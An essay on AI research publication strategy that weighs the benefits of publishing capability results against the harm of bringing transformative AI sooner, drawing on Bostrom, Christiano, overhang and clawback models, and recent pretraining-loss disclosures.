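# Publishing AI results that shorten timelines: when release still improves the outcome

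## How a published result can bring powerful AI closer

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), a post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The post also gives more concrete tests. For example, AI would qualify if it could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. It would also qualify if it could do everything human scientists do to develop a technology that then transformed the economy. The definition doesn't require AI to think like a person or outperform people at everything.

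Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until transformative AI exists. In May 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of it within twenty years, but warned that no data or argument supported a confident forecast. A result shortens timelines if it makes transformative AI arrive sooner. News that AI is progressing faster than expected may lead forecasters to revise their estimates, but it doesn't change the arrival date unless somebody acts on it.

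An earlier date for advanced AI is worrying because it leaves less time to prepare. The philosopher Bostrom (2016) gave the reasoning in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. Researchers may not have worked out how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend by the time advanced AI becomes possible. Extra openness probably helps general AI research more than safety research, because safety researchers tend to share their work anyway. So if publishing brings advanced AI forward by Δ months and the completion of the safety work by only δ months, there are Δ − δ fewer months to finish that work before advanced AI arrives. Institutions and international coordination also improve with time, and they would have less time to improve. A publication's acceleration harm is the harm caused by this lost time.

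Some researchers argue for publishing certain results even if they shorten timelines, because what people learn from them, or build because of them, is worth more than the lost time. Judging that argument first requires understanding how a paper or a chart can make powerful AI arrive sooner.

### Five kinds of result

Some of the results at issue are measurements of what models can do. In the summer of 2023, ARC Evals (now called METR) described how it had tested GPT-4 and Claude as language model agents, which are systems that use a language model and tools to carry out tasks over many steps.

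Some published results show how to get more out of existing models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which researchers at Google described in 2022, gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This improves its answers to arithmetic and logic problems without changing the model itself.

Algorithmic insights change how developers build or train a model. The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, underlies most of today's language models.

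Safety research can make AI more capable as a side effect, which is called a capabilities externality. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. They wanted AI to pursue goals nobody could write down as a formula. The technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, later helped turn raw language models into ChatGPT.

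Finally there are companies' internal records of their own progress. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the pretraining loss of the company's base models. A base model is a language model after the first and longest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict text, and before the later stages that make it a useful assistant. Pretraining loss is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) the formula is

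L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

and perplexity is e to the power L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely words. OpenAI's record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of the company's own code.

### How publication speeds things up

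Most obviously, other labs can copy a published result. A lab that finds a better training method has gone through failed experiments to get there, while a competitor who reads the paper can skip those and only has to implement the method. Methods and code are also what economists call non-rival goods, meaning that one lab can use them without leaving less for others. Bostrom notes that open exchange reduces duplicated work too, since people who would have spent a year rediscovering the method can spend it on the next problem.

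A toy model in a footnote of Bostrom's paper illustrates how much publication could matter. Suppose powerful AI needs k key ideas, and each researcher comes up with any given idea at a rate r per year. After y years, a group of n researchers has a particular idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−rny), and has all of them with probability p^k. Bostrom used the model to compare large groups with small ones, but it also applies to publication. Take ten groups working in secret, five necessary ideas, and a period long enough that each group has an even chance of finding any given idea. One group already has the first idea. If it keeps quiet, the chance that at least one group has all five by the end of the period is about 30%. If it publishes the idea, the chance is about 48%. If all ten groups pool everything they find, it is above 99%. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, and it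 surely exaggerates the effect, because staff who change employers take ideas with them, which makes real secrecy less complete than the model assumes.

Publication also helps researchers decide where to look, even when they cannot copy the result. A lab has far more ideas than it has computing power to test at full scale, so it gains a lot from knowing which lines of work have succeeded elsewhere. OpenAI's record is a mild example. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that the base models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must then have come from later stages of training and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The base models improve again from GPT-5.3 on. A competitor would want to know this when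 deciding how to split its budget between the stages.

A publication can also bring powerful AI closer just by showing that something works. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, a catalogue of the ways true information can do harm, observes that merely showing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes others more likely to succeed in building one. They no longer have to fear that the effort is futile. In AI, this fear can deter investment because large training runs are so expensive. A run that costs $1 billion and would be worth $3 billion if it succeeded is a bad bet at a one-in-four chance of success and a good bet at one in two. A publication that moves an investor from the first estimate to the second can lead them to fund the run, even if it discloses no method.

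OpenAI's record had some of this effect on beliefs straight away. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. On the day of OpenAI's post, the machine learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed it as evidence from inside a closed lab that this stage of training still brings gains. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which thezvi doubts but considers possible. OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. Raschka's response shows an effect on beliefs, but any effect on spending is still an inference.

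A good test also speeds up AI development, because developers improve models by trial and error. They train several small models that differ in one respect, measure each, keep the best variant and repeat. The faster and more reliable the measurement, the more rounds they can complete in a month. Pretraining loss is useful for this because it falls smoothly as models grow, often close to the curve L = E + A/C^α, where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and E, A and α are constants that developers estimate from small runs. They can then predict the loss of a run a thousand times larger before paying for it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Developers use public benchmarks in the same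 way for abilities such as coding, so publishing a hard, well-made set of tasks to warn people about a dangerous ability also gives developers a target.

The kinds of result differ in which of these channels they open:

| Kind of result | Others copy a method | Research gets a direction | Proof attracts investment | Developers gain a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements of what models can do | Rarely | Yes, toward the weaknesses they expose | Yes, if the scores surprise people | Yes, if the tasks come with the scores |
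| Ways of getting more out of existing models | Yes, and cheaply | Yes | Yes | No |
| Algorithmic insights | Yes | Yes | Yes, once someone shows them working at scale | Seldom |
| Safety research with a capabilities externality | Yes, if the safety method also makes models more useful | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Companies' internal records | No | A little | Yes, mainly this | Hardly |

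Loss is a very good test, but developers have used it for years, so the idea in the last row was not new. OpenAI released a set of scores, and a rival without OpenAI's code cannot run the same test on its own models.

Other developers also need details to copy a result, but they need almost none to learn that it is possible. A company that announces a striking score and withholds the method prevents copying but still shows them that the score is achievable. Bostrom makes a similar distinction between data hazards, where the specifics are dangerous, and idea hazards, where the general idea is enough for a capable reader to work out the rest.

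More openness does not always speed up progress, however. Companies invest in research partly because they expect to have the results to themselves for a while, so a rule that forced everyone to publish could reduce that investment. Bostrom could not settle whether such a rule would speed AI up or slow it down. This incentive problem mostly doesn't arise when a single developer chooses to publish more, and Bostrom thought it plausible that doing so would speed AI up. The effect would probably be modest, because changing the pace of the field by much would take more than a marginal increase in openness.

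### The difference from misuse

Publishing a result that brings powerful AI closer poses what Bostrom calls a "development hazard", where progress in a field produces new capabilities with bad consequences, even without an enemy or rival. This is one kind of "information hazard", his term for any risk from spreading true information. People who call a publication dangerous usually mean something narrower, that it could help someone do a specific harm. The standard example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.

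Later work on publishing AI research has mostly kept to the narrower sense. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a July 2026 proposal, equates information-hazard risk with releasing material that "could meaningfully increase misuse capability". Partnership on AI, which brings companies and other organisations together to develop shared practices, focused its publication advice on malicious use, accidents and other unintended consequences.

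Misuse and acceleration call for different precautions. Misuse requires someone with bad intentions, so a researcher can leave out the key instructions, show them only to vetted colleagues, or do as computer security researchers do and warn the maker of the faulty software before telling the public. Acceleration requires no bad intentions. Advance warning doesn't prevent it, because there is no software flaw to fix. Vetting doesn't prevent it either, because the engineers who adopt a cheaper training method, and who are best placed to speed AI up, may be conscientious people at respected companies who would pass any vetting.

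A review that looks only for misuse will miss some results that bring transformative AI closer. For example, publishing 13 loss values can speed up AI development even though nobody could use them to build a weapon. A trick that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison may be a serious misuse hazard without bringing transformative AI any closer. Some results raise both problems, such as a training method that makes models much better at finding security holes.

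### From open publication to selective disclosure

Bostrom reported in 2016 that AI researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online as preprints, sometimes with the source code. Publishing served the companies' commercial interests, because able young researchers wanted to show what they could do, and a lab that kept their work secret would have had trouble hiring them. OpenAI, then newly founded, had made openness part of its brand. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the code, models and methods behind most leading AI systems were broadly available until 2020.

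Leading companies now disclose much less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100, with an average of 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of that fall may come from changes to the index, which had revised its questions and added companies. Many of the questions also concern products and their use more than research. But some developers clearly disclosed less. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 and none of the three in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

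It was unusual for OpenAI to publish its loss record, and Pachocki acknowledged that the record gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Kaplan wrote that "labs rarely share this kind of data" twelve days later, in the post that published Anthropic's own loss curve.

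## The argument: comparing outcomes with and without publication

When Pachocki released OpenAI's loss record, the post judged that the industry's urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed the cost of informing competitors. That is a short version of the argument for publishing results that shorten timelines. It skips the hard part, because Pachocki estimated neither side, and the cost in question was not that transformative AI would arrive sooner. The full argument has four premises:

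1. What matters is the whole distribution of outcomes, meaning the possible results of building transformative AI, from very good to catastrophic, each with its probability. The arrival date is one influence on it.
2. Publishing a result changes other influences too: what people understand about AI, how close the race between developers is, what kind of AI they build, and who controls it.
3. For some results, these other changes are good on balance and outweigh the harm from lost time (the acceleration cost).
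4. For some of those results, no partial release does better than full publication. A partial release means publishing only some of the result, or publishing it later or to fewer people.

So researchers should publish the results that meet all these conditions.

Few people would reject the first premise. Those who want more time want it for something, such as safety research or new laws, and an extra year that nobody used would be worth little. The second premise is also modest, since it allows that the other changes may be bad. Most of the dispute is about whether the benefits outweigh the lost time. People easily forget the last premise because "should we publish this?" sounds like a yes-or-no question, when there are usually several ways to publish.

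### The decision rule

The expected value of a choice is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. The argument recommends publishing if

E[V | publish] > E[V | withhold]

where V is the value of the outcome. Withholding doesn't guarantee that nobody else learns the result, since another lab may find it a few months later. The comparison is between two realistic futures, and only the difference between them counts.

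Nobody can calculate either side directly, but the difference splits into two parts that are easier to think about. Write F(T, x) for the expected value of a future in which transformative AI arrives at date T and everything else that matters is in condition x. Publishing brings the date forward by m months, to T − m, and changes the other conditions from x to x′. The net effect is

F(T − m, x′) − F(T, x) = [F(T, x′) − F(T, x)] − [F(T, x′) − F(T − m, x′)]

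The first bracket is the benefit B, which is what the changed conditions would be worth if the arrival date stayed the same. The second is the acceleration cost. If every lost month does about the same harm h, that cost is m × h, which gives

net effect ≈ B − m × h

The net effect of publication is the benefit, B, minus the product of the months lost and the harm per month, h. It is zero when the months lost equal B / h.

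The assumption of constant harm is reasonable for a few weeks but poor for several years. The benefit and the harm per month also aren't fully independent. If governments start preparing seriously because of a publication, each month of preparation becomes more valuable, so losing one does more harm.

Here is an example with invented figures. A lab has test results showing what current AI agents can do. If it withholds them, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Publishing them would lead to better precautions, which would lower that chance by 0.1 percentage points. It would also bring transformative AI forward by half a month, and each month of acceleration adds 0.1 points, so the acceleration would add 0.05 points. Overall, publishing would lower the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 19.95%. Publishing would still reduce the risk if it brought transformative AI forward by anything less than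 a month.

| Invented case | Benefit (points) | Months lost | Harm per month (points) | Net effect (points) | Break-even (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 | +0.05 | 1.0 |
| Few people act on the results | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.3 |
| Investors react strongly | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 1.0 |
| Preparation time is worth more | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.025 | 0.4 |

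In the starting estimates, the benefit is twice the harm. An error of more than a factor of two in any one figure can therefore reverse the answer, and estimates this rough are often wrong by more than that.

Even with the starting figures, the lab shouldn't necessarily publish everything. Suppose releasing the scores but keeping the test tasks private would preserve 0.08 points of the benefit and shorten timelines by only a tenth of a month. The net effect would be +0.07 points, which is better than full publication because releasing the tasks too would add 0.02 points of benefit but 0.04 points of harm. The lab should therefore apply the rule to each separable part of a result. In *Research acceleration*, a 2026 post about OpenAI's data on how much AI speeds up its own research, someone who had joined OpenAI a week earlier asked readers which graphs were net positive to publish and which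 were net negative, a better question than whether OpenAI should have released the whole set.

### Bostrom: speed, competition and wider engagement

The argument draws mainly on two texts. The older one, a 2016 report by Bostrom that appeared as a journal article in 2017, is far from an endorsement. In it, Bostrom asked how more openness would affect two problems. The control problem is how to design AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people and institutions that command such AI to use it for the common good.

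He divided the effects of openness into three groups. The first is the speed of AI development. The second is competition. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers will be closer together, and a leader who pauses for safety work may lose the lead. The third is wider engagement. Outsiders who can see what developers are doing can help with safety and prepare for what is coming.

Bostrom thought speed was the weakest of the three, partly because he expected openness to have only a modest effect on the pace of AI. He was also unsure whether faster progress would be bad overall, since it shortens the period in which humanity faces other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, without advanced AI to help. He was considering small increases in openness across the field, and a single algorithm that made training ten times cheaper could matter much more.

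This ranking is not a defence of publishing, because Bostrom thought competition mattered more than speed and expected competition to have a bad effect on the control problem. In the formula above, that effect belongs in B, along with the good done by wider engagement, so B can be negative. Someone could believe that a publication would not shorten timelines at all and still oppose it because it would make the race closer.

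His verdict therefore depends on what a developer is open about:

- **Safety techniques.** Sharing these is clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else.
- **Goals, values and governance.** Openness is generally welcome, because it builds trust and favours projects whose aims many people share.
- **Capabilities.** The effect is mixed. Society can prepare better, but in some models the race gets worse.
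- **Science and source code.** The danger is greatest near the end of the race. Early on, openness costs less, because the information would probably have spread by then anyway.

In the summary of his 2017 article, Bostrom favours "partial openness", which lets outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. He does not extend this to everything a project knows. His position supports publishing some kinds of result, but it also suggests that more selective publication will often be better than full publication.

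### Christiano: sharing what current systems can do

In July 2023, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, made a more direct case for publishing. The team at ARC Evals, which he had helped start, had asked him to set out his views. He mainly argued that sharing information about the capabilities and limits of existing AI systems, especially language model agents, significantly reduces the risks from powerful AI, even though this information may attract more investment or help people invest better.

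The claim covers test tasks and methods, the results of testing particular agents, and discussion of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. It also covers small improvements in agent design when these are hard to separate from the results. A tester may have to build a slightly better agent to find out what a model can do, and a reader can't interpret the score without knowing how the agent worked. The claim does not cover new ways of training the underlying models.

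Christiano thought ARC Evals should eventually share much more about its tests of GPT-4 and Claude than it was then prepared to. Its account left out the transcripts, the details of the agents and any in-depth discussion of the agents' strengths and weaknesses.

He had two largely independent reasons, so someone who accepts only one of them could still support publication. First, he thought developers and governments would take better precautions if they understood AI capabilities better. Second, he thought language model agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, and that slower progress later would partly offset faster progress on them now.

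However, while he tentatively guessed that better agent design was good on balance, he strongly discouraged people from working on it as a way to improve safety. Companies were already looking for the same improvements, so the extra effort would achieve little. Accepting some acceleration in order to inform people is different from trying to cause it. A project that only builds better agents has the downside of acceleration without most of the benefit of better understanding.

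Christiano guessed that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration. He called that ratio a wild guess and didn't consider his case complete or convincing. He presented it as one person's view, in about as much detail as opponents of sharing had given for theirs.

Estimates of the months lost are just as rough. In a 2023 exchange about ChatGPT, Christiano guessed that its release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while a critic guessed eight to sixteen. These two well-informed people differed by a factor of between two and sixteen about the effect of an event they had both just watched. A typical set of test results would presumably bring powerful AI forward by much less, since ChatGPT was a product launch that attracted worldwide attention.

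### How the answer depends on values

The harm per month depends on whose interests count, as well as on facts about the world. In 2016 Bostrom pointed out that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, could prevent most of those deaths, developing it sooner would be very valuable to people alive now. Philosophers call an outlook that gives priority to existing people "person-affecting". On a time-neutral view, a life in the distant future counts as much as one today.

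About 170,000 people die each day (Bostrom, 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). That is about 5.2 million a month, or 0.06% of everyone alive. If advanced AI ended nearly all these deaths as soon as it arrived, bringing it forward by one month would save about as many existing lives, in expectation, as cutting the chance of human extinction by 0.06 percentage points.

In the worked example, each lost month added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe is extinction, someone who counts only existing people should subtract 0.06 points, leaving about 0.04. The harm from half a month of acceleration then falls from 0.05 points to 0.02, and the net benefit of publishing rises from 0.05 to 0.08. If a lost month added only 0.05 points of risk, acceleration itself would be beneficial on this view. These figures probably overstate the gain from acceleration,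 since new medicines take time to develop and deliver. They also count lives rather than years of life.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett 2026) defends faster AI on roughly these grounds. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Those cases reduce the risk by 10 and 0.1 points per year of delay, and the break-even rate from Bostrom's death figures, about 0.76, lies between them. Barnett says nearly a billion people would die of disease and ageing during the ten-year delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, the total from all causes is closer to 620 million, but this doesn't change the verdict. Barnett also thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and delay would barely reduce the risk. Anyone who agrees has little need for the argument for publishing despite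 acceleration, because they don't consider acceleration harmful.

The trade-off between delay and risk is very different on a time-neutral view. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that humanity's future could contain so many lives that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of what humanity could achieve. By that reasoning, getting the benefits of AI a month sooner would justify less than a hundred-millionth of a percentage point of added risk. The gain from earlier medicine is then negligible, and the case for publishing depends almost entirely on whether it makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely.

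Publication can still be better than secrecy on the time-neutral view. If the catastrophe in the worked example is existential, publication still has a net benefit of 0.05 points. People with very different values can agree to publish the same result, as long as it reduces the risk by more than the lost time increases it. They disagree about results that speed up AI and do little else.

Barnett rejects the huge numbers on the time-neutral side, arguing that people can't predict a policy's effects over billions of years and that, unlike an asteroid, AI systems that destroyed humanity could build a civilisation of their own. Humanity's destruction would still be a disaster for the eight billion people alive now, but it wouldn't leave the universe empty. This reply works only if the AI civilisation would be nearly as valuable as a human one. Anyone who expects it to contain no conscious experience,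 or to pursue worthless goals, has as much reason as before to put existential risk first.

How bad a closer race is also depends on what people value. In a footnote to the 2016 report, Bostrom noted that people who care mainly about those now alive might have reason to welcome close competition, because it would spread the benefits of AI more widely. A future civilisation could be so rich that a small share of its resources would be nearly as good for one person as a large share, so getting some share would matter much more than getting a large one.

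Even a strongly person-affecting view doesn't support speed at every stage. Bostrom's 2026 paper starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. If people have 40 years left without it and 1,400 with it, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%. But when the model allows waiting, the best policy is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because safety work goes fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. A publication that brought the capability sooner but left the leading developer no room to pause could therefore leave even people who want AI soon worse off. Bostrom leaves the time-neutral case for later work.

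### Whether the estimates are too uncertain to use

All the figures in the formula are guesses, and no one can observe what would have happened if a lab had chosen differently. Christiano argued that a lab in doubt can't treat withholding as a safe default, because trying to limit public understanding of AI could itself end in catastrophe, for example if developers underestimated their own systems and took too few precautions. Since both choices carry serious risks, he thought people should go by their best estimates of the harms and benefits.

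I think "no safe default" is right as far as it goes, but it only rules out treating uncertainty as a reason for secrecy.

 It doesn't show that anyone's estimate favours publishing.

The estimates may also be biased. The AI safety company Conjecture argued in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that money, prestige and publications all reward people for making AI more capable. People will therefore find arguments for this work sooner than they find the counterarguments, and any one group can act on the arguments in favor without asking the others. Conjecture concluded that the case for advancing capabilities "should be overwhelming", not just convincing.

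This applies best to companies that profit from the progress they defend. An organisation that publishes test results has less money at stake, though it still gains attention. Christiano expected readers to be suspicious because his arguments all supported the same conclusion. He said he had supported ARC Evals because he already thought its work had large benefits and small downsides, so he wasn't inventing reasons afterwards. That explains why his arguments agree, but it gives a sceptic no independent reason to trust his original judgement.

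Conjecture also warned that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher excuses their own. Researchers can miss this when they apply the formula to one paper at a time. A hundred papers that each shorten timelines by two days shorten them by more than six months in total, and each month lost may do more harm as the remaining time shrinks. The benefits may not grow as quickly, since people learn less from the tenth warning about the same ability than from the first. A lab that publishes regularly should therefore estimate the effect of its whole publication policy as well as that of each paper.

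A lab can express the demand for an overwhelming case as a minimum ratio of estimated benefit to estimated harm. Suppose the lab has overestimated the benefit by a factor of two and underestimated both the months lost and the harm per month by the same factor. Its ratio is then eight times too high. If it had estimated a ratio of five, the low end of Christiano's guess, publishing would do net harm. If it had estimated ten, publishing would still do slightly more good than harm.

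## Overhang: when faster progress now means slower progress later

The formula for the net effect of publishing, B − m × h, treats every month lost to acceleration as permanently lost and every month as equally valuable. Christiano doubted both assumptions in his 2023 post. He thought slower progress later would give back some of the time lost to faster progress now, and that the later time would be worth more. If he was right, bringing transformative AI closer may do much less harm than it seems to, and sometimes none.

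### How neglect stores up progress

An overhang is room for quick progress that builds up when developers neglect one input to AI, and that they use up fast once somebody invests in it. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on scaling up language models. Christiano asked what would happen if the agents that ran on those models mattered a lot to what AI could do, but companies spent only millions on them. A small extra investment in agents could then improve AI considerably. Sooner or later companies would notice, rush in, and make years' worth of easy improvements almost at once. Earlier work on agents would make some of those improvements while the models were still weak, leaving fewer for the rush.

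Suppose better models add one unit of capability a year, and easy improvements to agent design could add three more in total. Developers could ignore agents for four years and make all those improvements in the fifth, or they could make them at a steady rate.

| End of year | Capability if developers neglect agents until year 5 | Capability if they improve agents steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
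| 2 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 |

AI reaches level 8 at the same time in both futures, but going from level 4 to level 8 takes one year with neglect and two and a half years with steady work. If AI becomes dangerous at level 4, steady work gives people an extra year and a half to deal with dangerous systems before AI reaches level 8, but those systems also arrive a year and a half sooner.

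Rules can create an overhang too. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's point that if labs had to limit pretraining, they could spend that time finding better ways to train models. Labs could then use those methods as soon as the limit ended.

### The arithmetic of clawback

Clawback is the share of lost time that comes back through slower progress later. Suppose a publication speeds up progress by one day now and slower progress returns c days later. If a later day is worth v times as much as a day now, the world loses 1 and gains c × v, counted in present days:

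net effect = cv − 1

The acceleration does good on balance if c > 1/v.

Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by a day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day (c = 0.5). He also guessed that an extra day with very powerful AI would be about twice as good as an extra day in 2023 (v = 2). Together, these guesses give a net effect of zero. He was sympathetic to values of c from 0 to 0.9, and at v = 2 the net effect over that range runs from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days.

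| Value of a later day (v) | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | +2.6 |

Christiano thought a day later on would often be worth much more than two days now, so he leaned towards thinking it was good to give up two days now to gain one later. He was still ambivalent about speeding up agents, because their success would also draw money into AI generally.

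Clawback reduces the harm from acceleration even when cv is less than 1. If m now stands for the initial acceleration, before clawback, the harm is m × h × (1 − cv). In the earlier example, publishing the lab's test results had a benefit of 0.10 percentage points and accelerated progress by half a month, with a harm of 0.10 points per month. With c = 0.5 and v = 1.5, the total harm falls from 0.05 points to 0.0125, and the lab could accept an initial acceleration of up to four months instead of one. Transformative AI would still arrive half a day sooner for every day of initial acceleration. Clawback halves the acceleration but cuts the harm by three quarters, because the time regained later is worth more than the time lost now.

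### Why "later" means a level of capability

In this argument, "now" means the period when AI is about as capable as it is at publication, and "later" means the period when AI is much more capable but people can still affect how things turn out. The terms refer to capability rather than calendar dates because the same day in 2028 would have more capable AI if progress sped up, so people trying to prepare would face a different situation. Acceleration changes how long the world spends at each level of capability.

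With more than two levels, the net effect is

Σ w(L) × ΔT(L)

where w(L) is the value of a day at capability level L and ΔT(L) is the number of days gained or lost there. Suppose a publication costs one day at today's level, worth 1. It returns 0.3 days at a middle level, worth 2 each, and 0.2 days at a high level, worth 5 each. The total is −1 + 0.6 + 1.0 = +0.6. If all of the half day came back at the middle level, the total would be zero. Days that come back after the outcome is settled count for nothing, however many there are.

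Christiano valued later days more because he expected technical work on risk to increase radically once AI systems became risky, and because researchers would be able to study failures in the laboratory on systems much closer to the ones they worry about. Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence relies on the same idea, since developers in the model pause after they have the system to study.

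The second was that governments respond mostly to what AI can do. Christiano thought one extra day for policy in 2023 was worth far more than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times. He didn't find it plausible that most useful policy research comes from altruists who would do the same work at any level of AI capability, because the amount and quality of that research had already grown along with AI.

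A different objection seems stronger to me-too enthusiasm about late time: some preparation can't wait for it.

A legislature may need two years to pass a law, and a new safety researcher needs time to train. An extra week with very powerful AI is worth little if the regulator that would use it doesn't exist yet. So the value of that week, v, depends on what people have done beforehand, and acceleration leaves them less time to do it.

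### Which kinds of progress give time back

Christiano noted that c must average zero over all forms of progress. If algorithms, chips, funding, the training of researchers and everything else AI depends on were all moved ahead by one day, every later level of capability would arrive exactly one day sooner, and no later slowdown would offset the gain.

That day can be split among the inputs. If input i contributes a share s_i and has clawback c_i, the total time returned is Σ s_i c_i, which has to be zero. If software contributed half the day and had a clawback of 0.4, the other inputs would need an average of −0.4. Some kinds of progress return time only because others take away more than they first appear to, so clawback can't excuse acceleration in general.

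Christiano expected clawback to be positive in areas with little investment, because they can expand easily later, and negative in areas with heavy investment. He estimated that it was above zero for software and spending specific to machine learning, and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware. A negative c means a day gained now grows into more than a day. At c = −0.4 and v = 2, the net effect is −1.8, almost twice the loss that a simple count of days would give.

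When a publication attracts investment, its effect depends on where the money goes. If a lab buys chips that already exist, it gets a quick boost, but the next boost has to wait for manufacturers to make more chips, and the one after that for new factories. Christiano thought this kind of spending could slow progress later. Paying for additional factories instead increases the supply of computing power for years.

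### Whether progress builds momentum instead

Christiano doubted that early progress in AI leads to faster progress later. He had heard the argument that success attracts customers, money and talent, which produce more success, but he had never seen anyone lay it out properly, and he thought the previous ten years of AI pointed the other way. He imagined that humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with a larger research community and more, but worse, computers. He thought this would have reduced the risk, because any further increase in spending would have been very difficult and easier to regulate. He didn't think the same applied in 2023. By then society was investing much more in understanding AI, and he expected further acceleration to be harmful on balance.

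Reinforcement learning offers a partial test. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and developers reinforce the behaviour that scores well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI found that AI capabilities accelerated around the time developers used more reinforcement learning and gave models more computing power to reason with. One of Epoch's four measures showed no acceleration, and it was based on a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

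The scale-up of reinforcement learning in 2025 looks like developers using up an overhang, but it didn't produce a very large jump in progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year as companies scaled up the method. He looked at the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length had historically doubled about every 210 days, but in 2025 it doubled about every 135, so progress was perhaps 50% faster. Companies can't instantly spend a thousand times more on a neglected method, because they also have to make it work at the larger scale.

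The slower progress that should follow an overhang is harder to find. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was far ahead of the company's earlier models, and a slowdown afterward seemed plausible. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute might explain the jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the same possibility and said later models might return to a slower pace. As of October, however, Anthropic's models were still improving quickly. This doesn't refute clawback, since progress might have been even faster without the earlier jump.

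OpenAI's pretraining may be a clearer case of stored-up progress. Its pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, and gw thinks ordinary causes could explain this (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its computing power grew. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of research and spare computing power within months. If gw is right, the decline should slow again when the backlog runs out. A continued fast decline would favour other explanations, including AI doing more of the research.

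Christiano's estimate of c = 0.5 for agents depended on low investment in them. Companies have since scaled up the training that makes models work as agents, so by his rule, c should now be lower.

### What happens when AI speeds up AI research

AI systems that help with AI research might seem to guarantee a negative c, because a better model now helps build the next one sooner. A simple model gives a less obvious answer. Write the speed of progress as

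speed = k(t) × g(A)

where A is the capability of AI. The factor g(A) covers everything that depends on how advanced AI already is, including its help with research and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The factor k(t) covers inputs that grow with the calendar regardless of what AI can do, such as additional staff and chip factories.

Dividing progress by g(A) leaves a quantity that builds up at the rate k(t). A one-day lead today is worth k(0) units of it. By time t the world covers k(t) units a day, so the lead has shrunk to k(0)/k(t) days. Therefore

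c = 1 − k(0)/k(t)

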